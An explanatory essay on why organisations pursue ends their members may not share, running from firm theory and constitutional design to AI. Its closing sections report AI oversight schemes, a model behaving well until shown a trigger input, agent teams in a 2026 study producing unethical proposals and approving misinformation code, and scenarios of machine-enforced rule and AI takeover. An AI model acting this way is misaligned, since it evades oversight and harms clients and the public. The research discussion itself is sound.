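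This result is called *Fisher separation*, after the economist Irving Fisher, because it separates how a firm should earn money from how its owners like to spend it. The result also holds when there is risk if markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims to money at every date and in every possible event. A sister who fears a drought can then insure herself against it, so she doesn't need to ask the company to plant hardier but less profitable trees.

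If the impatient sister had to pay 30 per cent to borrow, she could raise only $92 and would rather have $100 now. The firm must also be too small to affect the prices its owners face. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) mentions a General Motors shareholder who also buys its cars, and so may want low prices even if they reduce profit. A shareholder who works there may want high wages. Someone who owns shares in every car maker may want them all to avoid a price war. Owners can therefore disagree about what a firm should do, but in each of these cases at least some of them want what it does.

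### Harm that owners cannot undo

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Shareholders who want to help a charity can give it their dividends, so the company does not need to donate for them.

Hart and Zingales accept this argument as it applies to charity. They think it fails when a company causes harm that its owners care about, and avoiding the harm would have cost the company less than undoing it would cost the owners. Walmart, for example, sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who worries about shootings could spend her dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it might be cheaper for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

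Suppose a lamp factory can earn $150 by a dirty method that does $60 of harm to strangers, or $100 by a clean method that does none. In Hart and Zingales's model, each owner gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to harm she feels responsible for. She votes for the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. The size of her holding makes no difference, because the model scales both her profit and her share of the responsibility to it. If every owner has a weight of 0.9, they will vote unanimously to make their company worth a third less than it could be. If their weights differ, the median owner's weight settles the vote.

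In this model, competition can strengthen such scruples. Suppose the factory makes 25 lamps, which cost $4 each by the dirty method and $6 by the clean one, and the price falls from $10 to $5. The clean method now loses money, so the owners must either pollute or close. Closing costs them only $25 in profit, and any owner with a weight above about 0.42 will vote for it. Hart and Zingales warn that this argument ignores staff who want the factory to survive, and owners who may care less about ethics as they get poorer. A dirtier rival might also take over the factory's customers.

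### A firm as a set of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) applied the fourth view to business and called it misleading to ask what a firm wants. On their account, a firm is a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts between owners, employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. They each pursue their own aims, and the firm's conduct is the equilibrium they reach, much as the price of wheat results from many separate trades and not from anything the market wants.

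Their best-known example is a manager who spends the firm's money on himself. If he owns a share α of the firm, each dollar he spends costs him only α dollars, and the other owners pay the rest. Suppose he is considering five office improvements that cost the firm $10,000 each and are worth $15,000, $9,000, $6,000, $3,000 and $500 to him.

| Share he owns | What each improvement costs him | Improvements he buys | Total cost to the firm | Total worth to him |
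|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Half | $5,000 | 3 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| A tenth | $1,000 | 4 | $40,000 | $33,000 |

If he founded the firm and is now selling nine-tenths of it, he will pay for this himself. Suppose the firm would be worth $1,000,000 if he bought only the first improvement. Buyers who foresee three more will value it at $970,000, so they will pay him $873,000 for their nine-tenths instead of $900,000. He loses $27,000 on the sale and $3,000 on the tenth he keeps, and gets $18,000 worth of enjoyment from the extra improvements. He ends up $12,000 worse off than if he could have believably promised not to buy them.

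The manager should therefore be glad to accept an auditor or a spending limit that costs less than $12,000, just as Myerson's ruler gained from a court that could depose him. *Agency costs* are the sum of what the owners spend on watching the manager, what he spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains.

The extra improvements are a small example of a firm doing something that nobody would have chosen at the outset. But once the shares are sold, the manager wants the improvements, so at least one member still supports what the firm does. Comparing a firm to a market doesn't show that the firm has no effective will, since the prison whose inmates kept it hot also had an effective will.

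### Goals that members bargain over

Richard Cyert and James March explained the same conflicts differently in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition whose members, including managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers, bargain over its goals. Some members accept money in return for going along with the others' goals, while some want a commitment on policy, such as a research budget or a promise to keep a particular plant open. The firm ends up with several targets, such as those for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and no agreed way of trading one off against another.

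A firm's goals can conflict. At a piano maker, the sales staff want every model in stock, the factory manager wants long runs of a single model, and the accountant wants an empty warehouse. Cyert and March thought firms usually leave such conflicts unresolved and attend to one goal at a time. When customers complain about delays, the piano maker fills its warehouse, and when the bank complains about debt, it empties the warehouse. This works because each goal only has to be met to an acceptable level, and because nobody looks at all of them together.

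In good years, firms also pay their members more than it takes to keep them. Cyert and March called this excess *organisational slack*. It lets a firm satisfy demands that would otherwise be incompatible, and gives it something to cut in a bad year. Jensen and Meckling would count a manager's expensive carpet as a loss to the owners, but for Cyert and March it may help keep him in the coalition, in which the owners are one party among several.

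French traced a corporation's intentions to its decision structure, but on this account the structure may produce opposite intentions in spring and autumn. Somebody in the firm supports each of them. The overall pattern is the theory's closest example of an end that nobody shares, because the sales staff, the factory manager and the accountant may all dislike the cost of filling and emptying the warehouse twice a year.

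### How scrupulous owners sell to a polluter

Hart and Zingales describe a more direct way a firm can end up doing what all its owners would have voted against, which they call *amoral drift*. Suppose the lamp factory uses the clean method and has 100 owners, who each hold one share and give harm a weight of 0.9. A share is worth $1.00 while the factory is clean and would be worth $1.50 if it were dirty.

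A bidder who cares only about money offers every owner $1.20 a share, however many accept. He plans to switch to the dirty method, and he announces that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force out the remaining owners at $1.05 a share.

| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| She refuses | $1.00 | $1.05 |

If the owners voted on the bid, each would compare her $1.00 with $1.20 minus 54 cents for her share of the harm, and they would all reject it. But each owner decides only whether to sell her own share, and she feels responsible for the harm only if her sale decides the outcome. If she thinks there is one chance in 100 of that, the harm counts for about half a cent, while selling gains her at least 15 cents. So they all sell. The bidder pays $120 for a factory that will earn him $150, and the factory starts to pollute.

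The result depends on what happens to owners who refuse. If the bidder had to pay them the same $1.20, an owner who expected him to succeed would lose nothing by refusing. If she could keep her share in the dirty factory, it would be worth $1.50, so she would do better to refuse whenever she expected enough others to sell. If he promised to buy only when a majority accepted, there would be two equilibria, one where everyone expects the bid to succeed and sells, and another where everyone expects it to fail and refuses.

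It also depends on how people think about responsibility. Someone who followed Kant's rule of acting only as she could want everyone to act would treat her sale as if it were a vote. With a weight of 0.9, she would refuse to sell.

There is no matching drift from dirty to clean. A buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty factory would have to pay its owners at least $150, and the clean factory would earn only $100. Hart and Zingales assume that the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from having prevented the harm, so in their model he doesn't make the offer. In 2007 the economist David Baron assumed instead that people enjoy doing good, and found that some would buy dirty companies to clean them up.

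Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeovers of this kind have mostly ended in the United States. Delaware courts have made it very hard to force shareholders out at a price well below the bid, and many companies have defences that effectively require a bidder to win a vote. They suspect that the drift continues because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. Martin Shkreli, whose company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, said that the law required him to do everything he could to increase his shareholders' returns. If directors act on this belief without asking the shareholders, a firm can pursue an end that its owners do not share simply because its managers assume they do.

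### How this differs from a hated state

Owners may sell to a bidder they would all vote to stop, much as citizens may obey a state they would all vote to end, because one person's refusal achieves almost nothing and carries a penalty. The penalty is a lower price for an owner who holds out and prison for a citizen who does.

However, citizens who expect a revolt to succeed may join it, whereas in the table above an owner does better by selling, no matter what she expects the others to do. A rumour that everyone is about to refuse might therefore bring down the state, but it could not save the clean factory. The owners also get $1.20 for something worth $1.00 to them as an investment, while strangers suffer the harm.

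More importantly, the owners do not stay in a firm whose conduct they reject. One owner who wants money has replaced 100 who wanted clean production, and the factory then does what its new owner wants. Amoral drift can explain how a firm comes to pollute against the wishes of all its former owners, but not how a firm could keep acting against the wishes of all its current ones.

Staff can leave too, so a firm that all its employees despised would have to pay them more than its competitors paid theirs. Only a very profitable firm could afford this for years. Being able to leave protects workers less if their town has a single large employer or their visas depend on their jobs. Their position is closer to that of a state's subjects, who can't easily leave.

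The freedom to leave can also make a firm's conduct harder to change. Hart and Zingales argue that when scrupulous investors sell their shares in a polluting company, less scrupulous ones buy them, which leaves the shareholders least likely to vote for a change. Hart and Zingales recommend that scrupulous investors keep their shares and vote.

### What people do when no one of them decides

The idea of amoral drift depends on people accepting harm more readily when their own choice probably makes no difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this on 252 people in Bonn, most of them students. After watching a video of mice being gassed, some decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed this way, or take nothing and let it live. Others decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each person who chose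 the money got €10, but if even one member of the group chose it, eight mice died.

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent chose the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, and a difference of this size would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

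Every mouse in every group died, mostly because it took only one of the eight members to accept the money. Even if people had behaved in groups exactly as they did alone, all eight would have refused it less than 1 per cent of the time. When any one member can commit a group to an act, the group will do it very often, even if most members are against it. The change in how people behave when they are in a group matters more for organisations that need many members to take part.

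That change seems to come from how likely people thought their own choice was to settle the matter. Those who thought it likely chose the money much less often. People who took the money might have played down their influence as an excuse, so in a second experiment Falk and colleagues asked outsiders to guess how likely a participant's choice was to be decisive. The outsiders' guesses were about the same as the participants' own, and both were far too high.

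In this second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When participants repeated the choice, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among people deciding alone. When group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, almost everyone took the money once somebody had cancelled the donation.

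In the experiment with mice, about 18 per cent of those who were sure that their choice made no difference still refused the money. But such refusals do not reliably stop a firm that needs only one willing employee. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, later said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him.

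The experiments are better evidence for the psychology behind amoral drift than for any claim about real takeovers. The participants were strangers who met once, and no manager, law or reputation constrained them. They were also told that the choice they made was harmful, whereas many shareholders don't get that information.

### What shareholders vote for

Amoral drift matters only if owners really prefer clean production. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales report a dramatic rise in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that may lower a company's market value. Support for environmental and social proposals at American companies then fell after 2021. Neither trend is good evidence that owners changed their minds, because most owners do not cast the votes themselves.

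When Friedman wrote in 1970, households held about 80 per cent of publicly traded shares in the United States. According to Hart and Zingales, their share had fallen to 27 per cent by 2017, when institutions such as pension funds held 60 per cent. A fund manager may vote for profit because she thinks the law requires it, even if most pensioners would accept slightly smaller pensions in return for cleaner air. She may also support a climate proposal that they do not care about. Some funds survey their investors, but most funds that press companies on such issues set the goals themselves.

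American rules have also kept some questions from going to a shareholder vote. In 1951, a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses, on the ground that this was not a proper subject for shareholders. The regulator later made an exception for business decisions that raise important policy questions, and people still go to court over its limits.

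Hart and Zingales want companies and funds to poll their investors on a few basic choices, such as whether to give up some profit to stop selling certain weapons. Such polls would be cheap and would be the most direct way to find out whether firms pursue ends their owners reject. Some large fund managers have begun to let investors choose between ready-made voting policies, but these choices reveal little about how much money investors would give up. Hart and Zingales also concede that if owners' ethical concerns differ enough, there may be no option that wins a majority against every other, and market value may then be the best goal available.

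### How much of a firm's will is its chief executive's

If owners seldom decide, the firm may simply want what its chief executive wants. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tested for managers' personal influence by tracking about 500 managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. If a manager borrowed heavily at one firm and the next firm also borrowed more while she was there, some of the borrowing was probably her doing. Adding managers' identities to the firms' own characteristics explained, on average, a little over four percentage points more of the variation in firms' policies. The managers seemed to matter most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, interest coverage and cost-cutting.

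This effect is modest, and Bertrand and Schoar point out two possible explanations for it. A manager may impose her tastes on a firm whose board is too weak to stop her. Or a board that has already decided to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies, in which case the firm is pursuing its board's goal through her.

The effect may also be partly an illusion. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers explained the firms' policies about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, replies that this check can mislead when few managers change firms, because shuffling them then makes little difference even if their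 influence is real. He recommends testing each dataset separately. The original finding is therefore in doubt but not refuted.

A chief executive's unexpected absence gives cleaner evidence, as the deaths of national leaders did. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched chief executives' hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay reduced a firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average level. Investment also fell. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was ill.

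A firm's struggles might make its chief executive ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at illnesses that doctors do not attribute to stress, and at the deadliest diseases, for which people would not delay treatment until a quiet month. The results were similar. The effects were also large in family firms and in firms without a board, where power is concentrated. This resembles Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats who ruled without parties. But the companies studied were mostly small and medium-sized, according to the business school INSEAD (2020), and a chief executive's absence may matter less at a multinational.

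The Danish firms clearly depended on their chief executives' work, but this does not mean that they wanted what their chief executives wanted. A firm can perform worse when its chief executive is in hospital even if someone else chose its goals.

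## Designing what an organisation will want

The founders of a firm or a state can try to choose its goals in advance by writing rules that later members must work under. Some founders want the organisation to do more than follow its members' wishes, so they look for rules under which selfish people will govern fairly, or a group will stay honest even if some of its members do not.

### Setting officials against each other

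James Madison (1788) did not expect officials to be good. In *The Federalist 51*, he defended the proposed American constitution by arguing that rival interests could make up for "the defect of better motives". Each department of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their jobs or salaries. Officials also need the legal power to resist the other departments and a personal reason to use it. A senator who enjoys being powerful will defend the Senate against the president, which may benefit the public even if she never thinks about them.

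Madison's principle also guided the details. Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he wanted to split it into two chambers chosen in different ways. The executive is weaker and needs strengthening, but he doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do it, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

These rules protect citizens from their government, but Madison also wanted to protect minorities from the majority. He saw two ways to do it. One is to have a ruler whose will does not depend on society, such as a hereditary king. Such a ruler might defend the minority, but he might also side with the majority or turn against both. The other is to have a country with so many different interests that an unjust majority is unlikely to form.

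As an invented example, suppose one group proposes an unjust law, and each of the other groups has a 20 per cent chance of supporting it. In a republic of three equal groups, the proposer needs the support of one of the other two groups and has a 36 per cent chance of winning. In a republic of 15 equal groups, it needs seven of the other 14, and its chance is about 1 per cent. A fair law that each group has an 80 per cent chance of supporting would almost always pass in either republic.

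The calculation assumes that the groups decide separately. National parties weaken this protection by persuading groups to back each other's laws. They also weaken the rivalry between departments, since a senator may care more about helping a president from her own party than about the powers of the Senate. A variety of interests also does little to protect people who have no vote, and slavery lasted another 77 years after Madison wrote.

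### Why a king robs one group at a time

If a president breaks the law by ignoring the Senate, somebody still has to stop him. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials will respect limits on their power only if doing so is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist together. Resisting together is difficult because a ruler can wrong some citizens while leaving others alone. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, examines this problem in a society of one sovereign and two citizens.

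In an example with invented payoffs, a king has an income of 20, and his merchants and farmers have 50 each. He can seize 20 from the farmers. A group that resists loses 5. If both groups resist, the king falls and the farmers keep their property, but neither group can stop him alone.

| After the king tries to rob the farmers | King | Merchants | Farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 40 | 50 | 30 |
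| Only the farmers resist | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Only the merchants resist | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Both groups resist | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The farmers would resist if they expected the merchants to join them. But the merchants lose 5 by resisting and gain nothing this year, so they stay out. The farmers foresee this and submit, so in equilibrium the king can rob them every year. Robbing both groups would be riskier for him, because each would then gain from a joint revolt.

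If the same people face the same choice every year, there is a second equilibrium. Suppose each group expects the other to resist any seizure, whoever the victim is. Both also expect that if either group fails to help, nobody will ever resist again and the king will rob them both. Merchants lose 5 this year if they help the farmers, but 20 in every later year if they stay out. They will help if they value a coin next year at more than a fifth of a coin today. The king expects a joint revolt, so he takes nothing and keeps his income of 20.

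The second equilibrium requires both groups to agree on what counts as a seizure. If the farmers regard a new grain tax as robbery but the merchants think it is lawful, the merchants will not help the farmers resist it. A constitution can help by listing in advance the acts that everybody should resist. Ordeshook (1992), in *Constitutional stability*, credits Russell Hardin with the idea that constitutions are devices for coordination, not social contracts.

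England's Glorious Revolution is one of Weingast's main examples. In the early 1680s, the Crown took away the charters of towns where its Whig opponents were strong, and the Tories mostly accepted this. When James II threatened the Tories' own offices and Church, leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred monarchs from, among other things, raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Weingast observes that constitutions often form out of crises. The example suggests that this is because people have little reason to change their behaviour until the king harms them.

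A document alone does little to constrain a government. King John accepted Magna Carta in June 1215, and by autumn the Pope had annulled it and England was in civil war. In *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, Leeson and Suarez (2016) study how the charter eventually came to constrain the government. They argue that nobody can enforce a constitution unless it is self-enforcing, meaning the people it binds have their own reasons to follow it.

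*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within about 16 years. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that, to last, a constitution must help citizens coordinate against officials who break the rules and must also lower the stakes of politics. A party has less reason to cancel an election if its property is safe even when it loses.

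But an arrangement can be stable without being fair. The merchants and farmers could just as well promise to defend each other's right to rob the shepherds. A constitution lists the acts that people are to resist together. Whether this gives the state a better will than its members have depends on which acts it lists and whom it protects.

### Minds that vet their successors

Madison and Weingast took people's motives as given. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes institution design for a project that can also change its members. He imagines a project that uses *emulations*, computer programs that copy particular human brains closely enough to think as those people do. The project trusts its emulations and wants to make them cleverer, but worries that an enhancement might corrupt their motives.

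He suggests the project first enhance only a few of the emulations. A panel of unenhanced peers then studies the effects. If the panel is satisfied, the project extends the enhancement to everyone. If not, it gives the corrupted emulations no further enhancements and keeps them away from important decisions. The population becomes more capable in small steps, so the reviewers are never much less capable than the minds they review. Any corrupted minds would be a small minority, which should make it hard for them to take over.

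Emulations would be easier to examine than people. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) points out that testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same mind, some in very stressful situations. They could also watch the mind's internal activity for signs of lying.

Bostrom also describes a hierarchy in which less capable minds supervise more capable ones, the reverse of a firm that promotes its ablest staff. The cost of this need not get out of hand. Suppose the workers use 1,000 computers, their supervisors use 500, the supervisors' own supervisors use 250, and so on. However many levels there are, all the supervisors together use fewer than 1,000 computers, because

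1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

never adds up to more than 1. The overhead is therefore at most 100 per cent.

One of Bostrom's doubts about such schemes is that a test that works on one generation of minds may not work on an abler one, which might guess what the testers hope to see. Forethought describes a problem that testers could miss even if they were as clever as the machine. A machine might behave well until somebody shows it the prime factors of a certain enormous number. The testers can't find those factors, so they can't run the test, but the machine could recognise them by multiplying them together. Forethought suggests supervising the machine more closely when it receives an input that testers could not have produced, or using tools that let them read its reasoning directly.

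Risk also accumulates over many small steps. If reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of approving a corrupting enhancement in each round, the chance that they approve at least one in 50 rounds is about 64 per cent. Larger steps would mean fewer rounds but would widen the gap between the reviewers and the minds they review.

Bostrom also worries that weak supervisors might be overthrown. Like Hume's governors, they would have subjects who hold most of the force, but these subjects would also be cleverer than they are. Adding levels and panels gives the system more parts that can fail. If emulations have feelings and interests, the project may wrong them by subjecting them to stressful tests, or by excluding them from decisions because of changes the project itself made to them.

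Madison would probably also have asked what the reviewers stood to gain. If they want to be cleverer and expect to receive the enhancement once they approve it, they have a reason to find nothing wrong.

### Shared laws instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about future machines pay too much attention to the machines' values. He asks his readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. Most would want low prices, people they like and protection from theft, and few would look up how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson recommends judging robots in much the same way. He argues that sharing a law that lets humans and robots settle disputes peacefully matters most. Even if robots became vastly more capable than people, humans could live comfortably on their savings as long as the robots respected property.

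Hanson argues that the robots would go on respecting the law because they would also use it to keep the peace among themselves. This argument has the same weakness as the merchants' reason for defending the farmers. The merchants help only because they expect to lose their own property if they don't. Robots could easily tell human property from their own, so they might confiscate everything humans own and still trust each other, much as Myerson's ruler could rob people whom his court regarded as alien. Hanson's argument is stronger if humans and robots own firms together and owe each other money, because an attack on human property would then hurt many robots too.

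*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) also compares systems of many artificial agents to states, which combine different minds to achieve things no single person could. It uses checks and balances, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy, to describe how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what the state does. It argues that similar limits could apply to artificial systems. If so, agents that objected to what their system was doing might restrain it.

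### A consultancy staffed by copies of one model

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents that used the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly studied. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so any difference between team and individual had to come from the organisation, including the roles it gave its members.

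Shen and colleagues designed 12 tasks in which making money conflicted with behaving well. Ten were for a consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and a communications director wrote a proposal for the client. These ten tasks were based on real American enforcement actions, such as the one against Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a piece of software among several programmers.

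A panel of AI models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal fitted the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. On the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap averaged 2.92 points. Single agents refused more often, and refusals score very highly on ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

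In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities, who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans instead, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding such customers by postcode and offering them products that would keep them borrowing. Some members had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to document the bank's business reasons in case regulators asked. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

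Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two explanations. The first is that when a task is divided up, agents can overlook a constraint that applies to the whole task. An agent assigned to forecast revenue did so without asking whether the bank should be earning it, whereas an agent working alone could see the whole plan. As with a vote on premises, everyone could do their own part reasonably without anyone judging the result.

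The other explanation is that objections had little effect. Colleagues busy with their own tasks didn't respond to consultants who raised ethical concerns, and then stopped emailing them, so the director who wrote the proposal was less likely to hear from anyone who opposed it. In the software teams, another programmer had to approve each piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it. One agent wrote code that would recommend as much false news as possible, and the reviewer approved it even though the reviewer's own program was more balanced.

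Madison said that officials need both the power to resist and a personal reason to use it. The consultants who objected had a reason but could not stop the proposal. The software reviewers had the power to resist, but apparently not much reason to. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with different sizes, roles, chains of command and contact lists, and the results did not depend strongly on the structure. None of these versions changed who could veto a proposal, so the results do not show that Madison's remedy would fail.

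Some of the bad behaviour may have been ordinary incompetence. In one run of the news task, a team's documentation said that its system should limit misinformation, but another agent had written code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false, so 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. It is hard to say that this team wanted to spread false news. Still, its program attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's only 2.7 million, so a client who looked only at audience figures would have had no reason to correct it.

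Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the hospital task, agents decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
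| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Hospital | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly closed on two kinds of task but not on the third, the news task, where the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount. Better members can apparently make a better organisation, but not reliably.

Claude Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps, but OpenAI's GPT models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its teams worse at business than single agents. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that the gap exists for some models in some realistic settings. They chose tasks to bring out a conflict between profit and ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. Newer models may also behave differently.

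### Rule without human enforcers

The states described in earlier sections all relied on people who could refuse to carry out orders. Dragu and Polborn argue that such refusal is one way law can limit a ruler. If every official knows that an order is illegal, and knows that the others know it too, each can expect colleagues to refuse, which makes refusing safer. A ruler whose officials were obedient machines would not face this limit.

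Forethought divides successful rebellions into two types. In the first, people whose support the regime needs, such as the army, start the rebellion or allow it to happen. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters oppose them. If machines with the regime's goals took over all the essential jobs, the first type could no longer happen. The second would also fail if the regime were powerful enough compared with the population.

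Machines could therefore destroy the equilibrium that protected the merchants and farmers, which depended on the king falling if both groups resisted. If a machine army can defeat them together, each group loses 5 by resisting and gains nothing, so neither will resist and the king can rob both, even if the constitution's wording stays the same. The king would also no longer need captains, so he would have no reason to keep a court that could depose him.

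Such a regime might also outlive its ruler. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. A machine that stored the ruler's goals could keep running after the ruler died. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators seem to lose power for reasons other than ageing, and a loyal machine army could prevent some of those losses.

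The machines would also have to stay loyal. If three copies make a decision and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, a majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But copies that all hear the same persuasive argument may change their minds together. Forethought suggests having fresh copies that have not heard the argument judge those that have, much as Bostrom's unenhanced emulations judge enhanced ones. An institution that was very afraid of change could also ban philosophy.

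Forethought considers this the less certain part of its case. It knows of no convincing objection to complete stability, but it cannot rule out every way a machine's goals might change. Its claims are mainly about what is possible, not what is likely, and it accepts that nobody yet knows how to give advanced machines exactly the goals their makers intend. If people built advanced machines before solving that problem, the machines could end up ruling in place of the dictator, and citizens might not regain any power.

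*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any dictator planning it. States and firms serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each organisation may replace people with machines because its competitors are doing so. Every replacement gives organisations less reason to care what people want, and the result would be another equilibrium that hardly anyone had chosen.

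One objection is that soldiers and officials can foresee this. Like Myerson's captains, they have no reason to help a ruler who will soon be able to do without them. This could stop a ruler who announced the whole plan at once. It is less likely to stop one who replaces one department at a time, because the rest of the army may not risk a revolt to save the jobs of a few thousand clerks.

People may also keep their power without being useful. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, but democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Those votes count only if someone makes the losers of elections leave office. If machines do that job, whether votes count depends on whom the machines obey.

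The machines might also refuse. A single Claude agent would not help the bank exploit its customers, and an army that reliably refused illegal orders could be safer than a human one. However, a ruler who controlled the machines' training could choose what they refused, and Shen and colleagues' teams worked around members who objected. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* warns that computing may reduce the number of decision-makers involved in a state's actions. Copies of one machine would probably all respond the same way to an order to fire on a crowd, whereas human soldiers might each respond differently.
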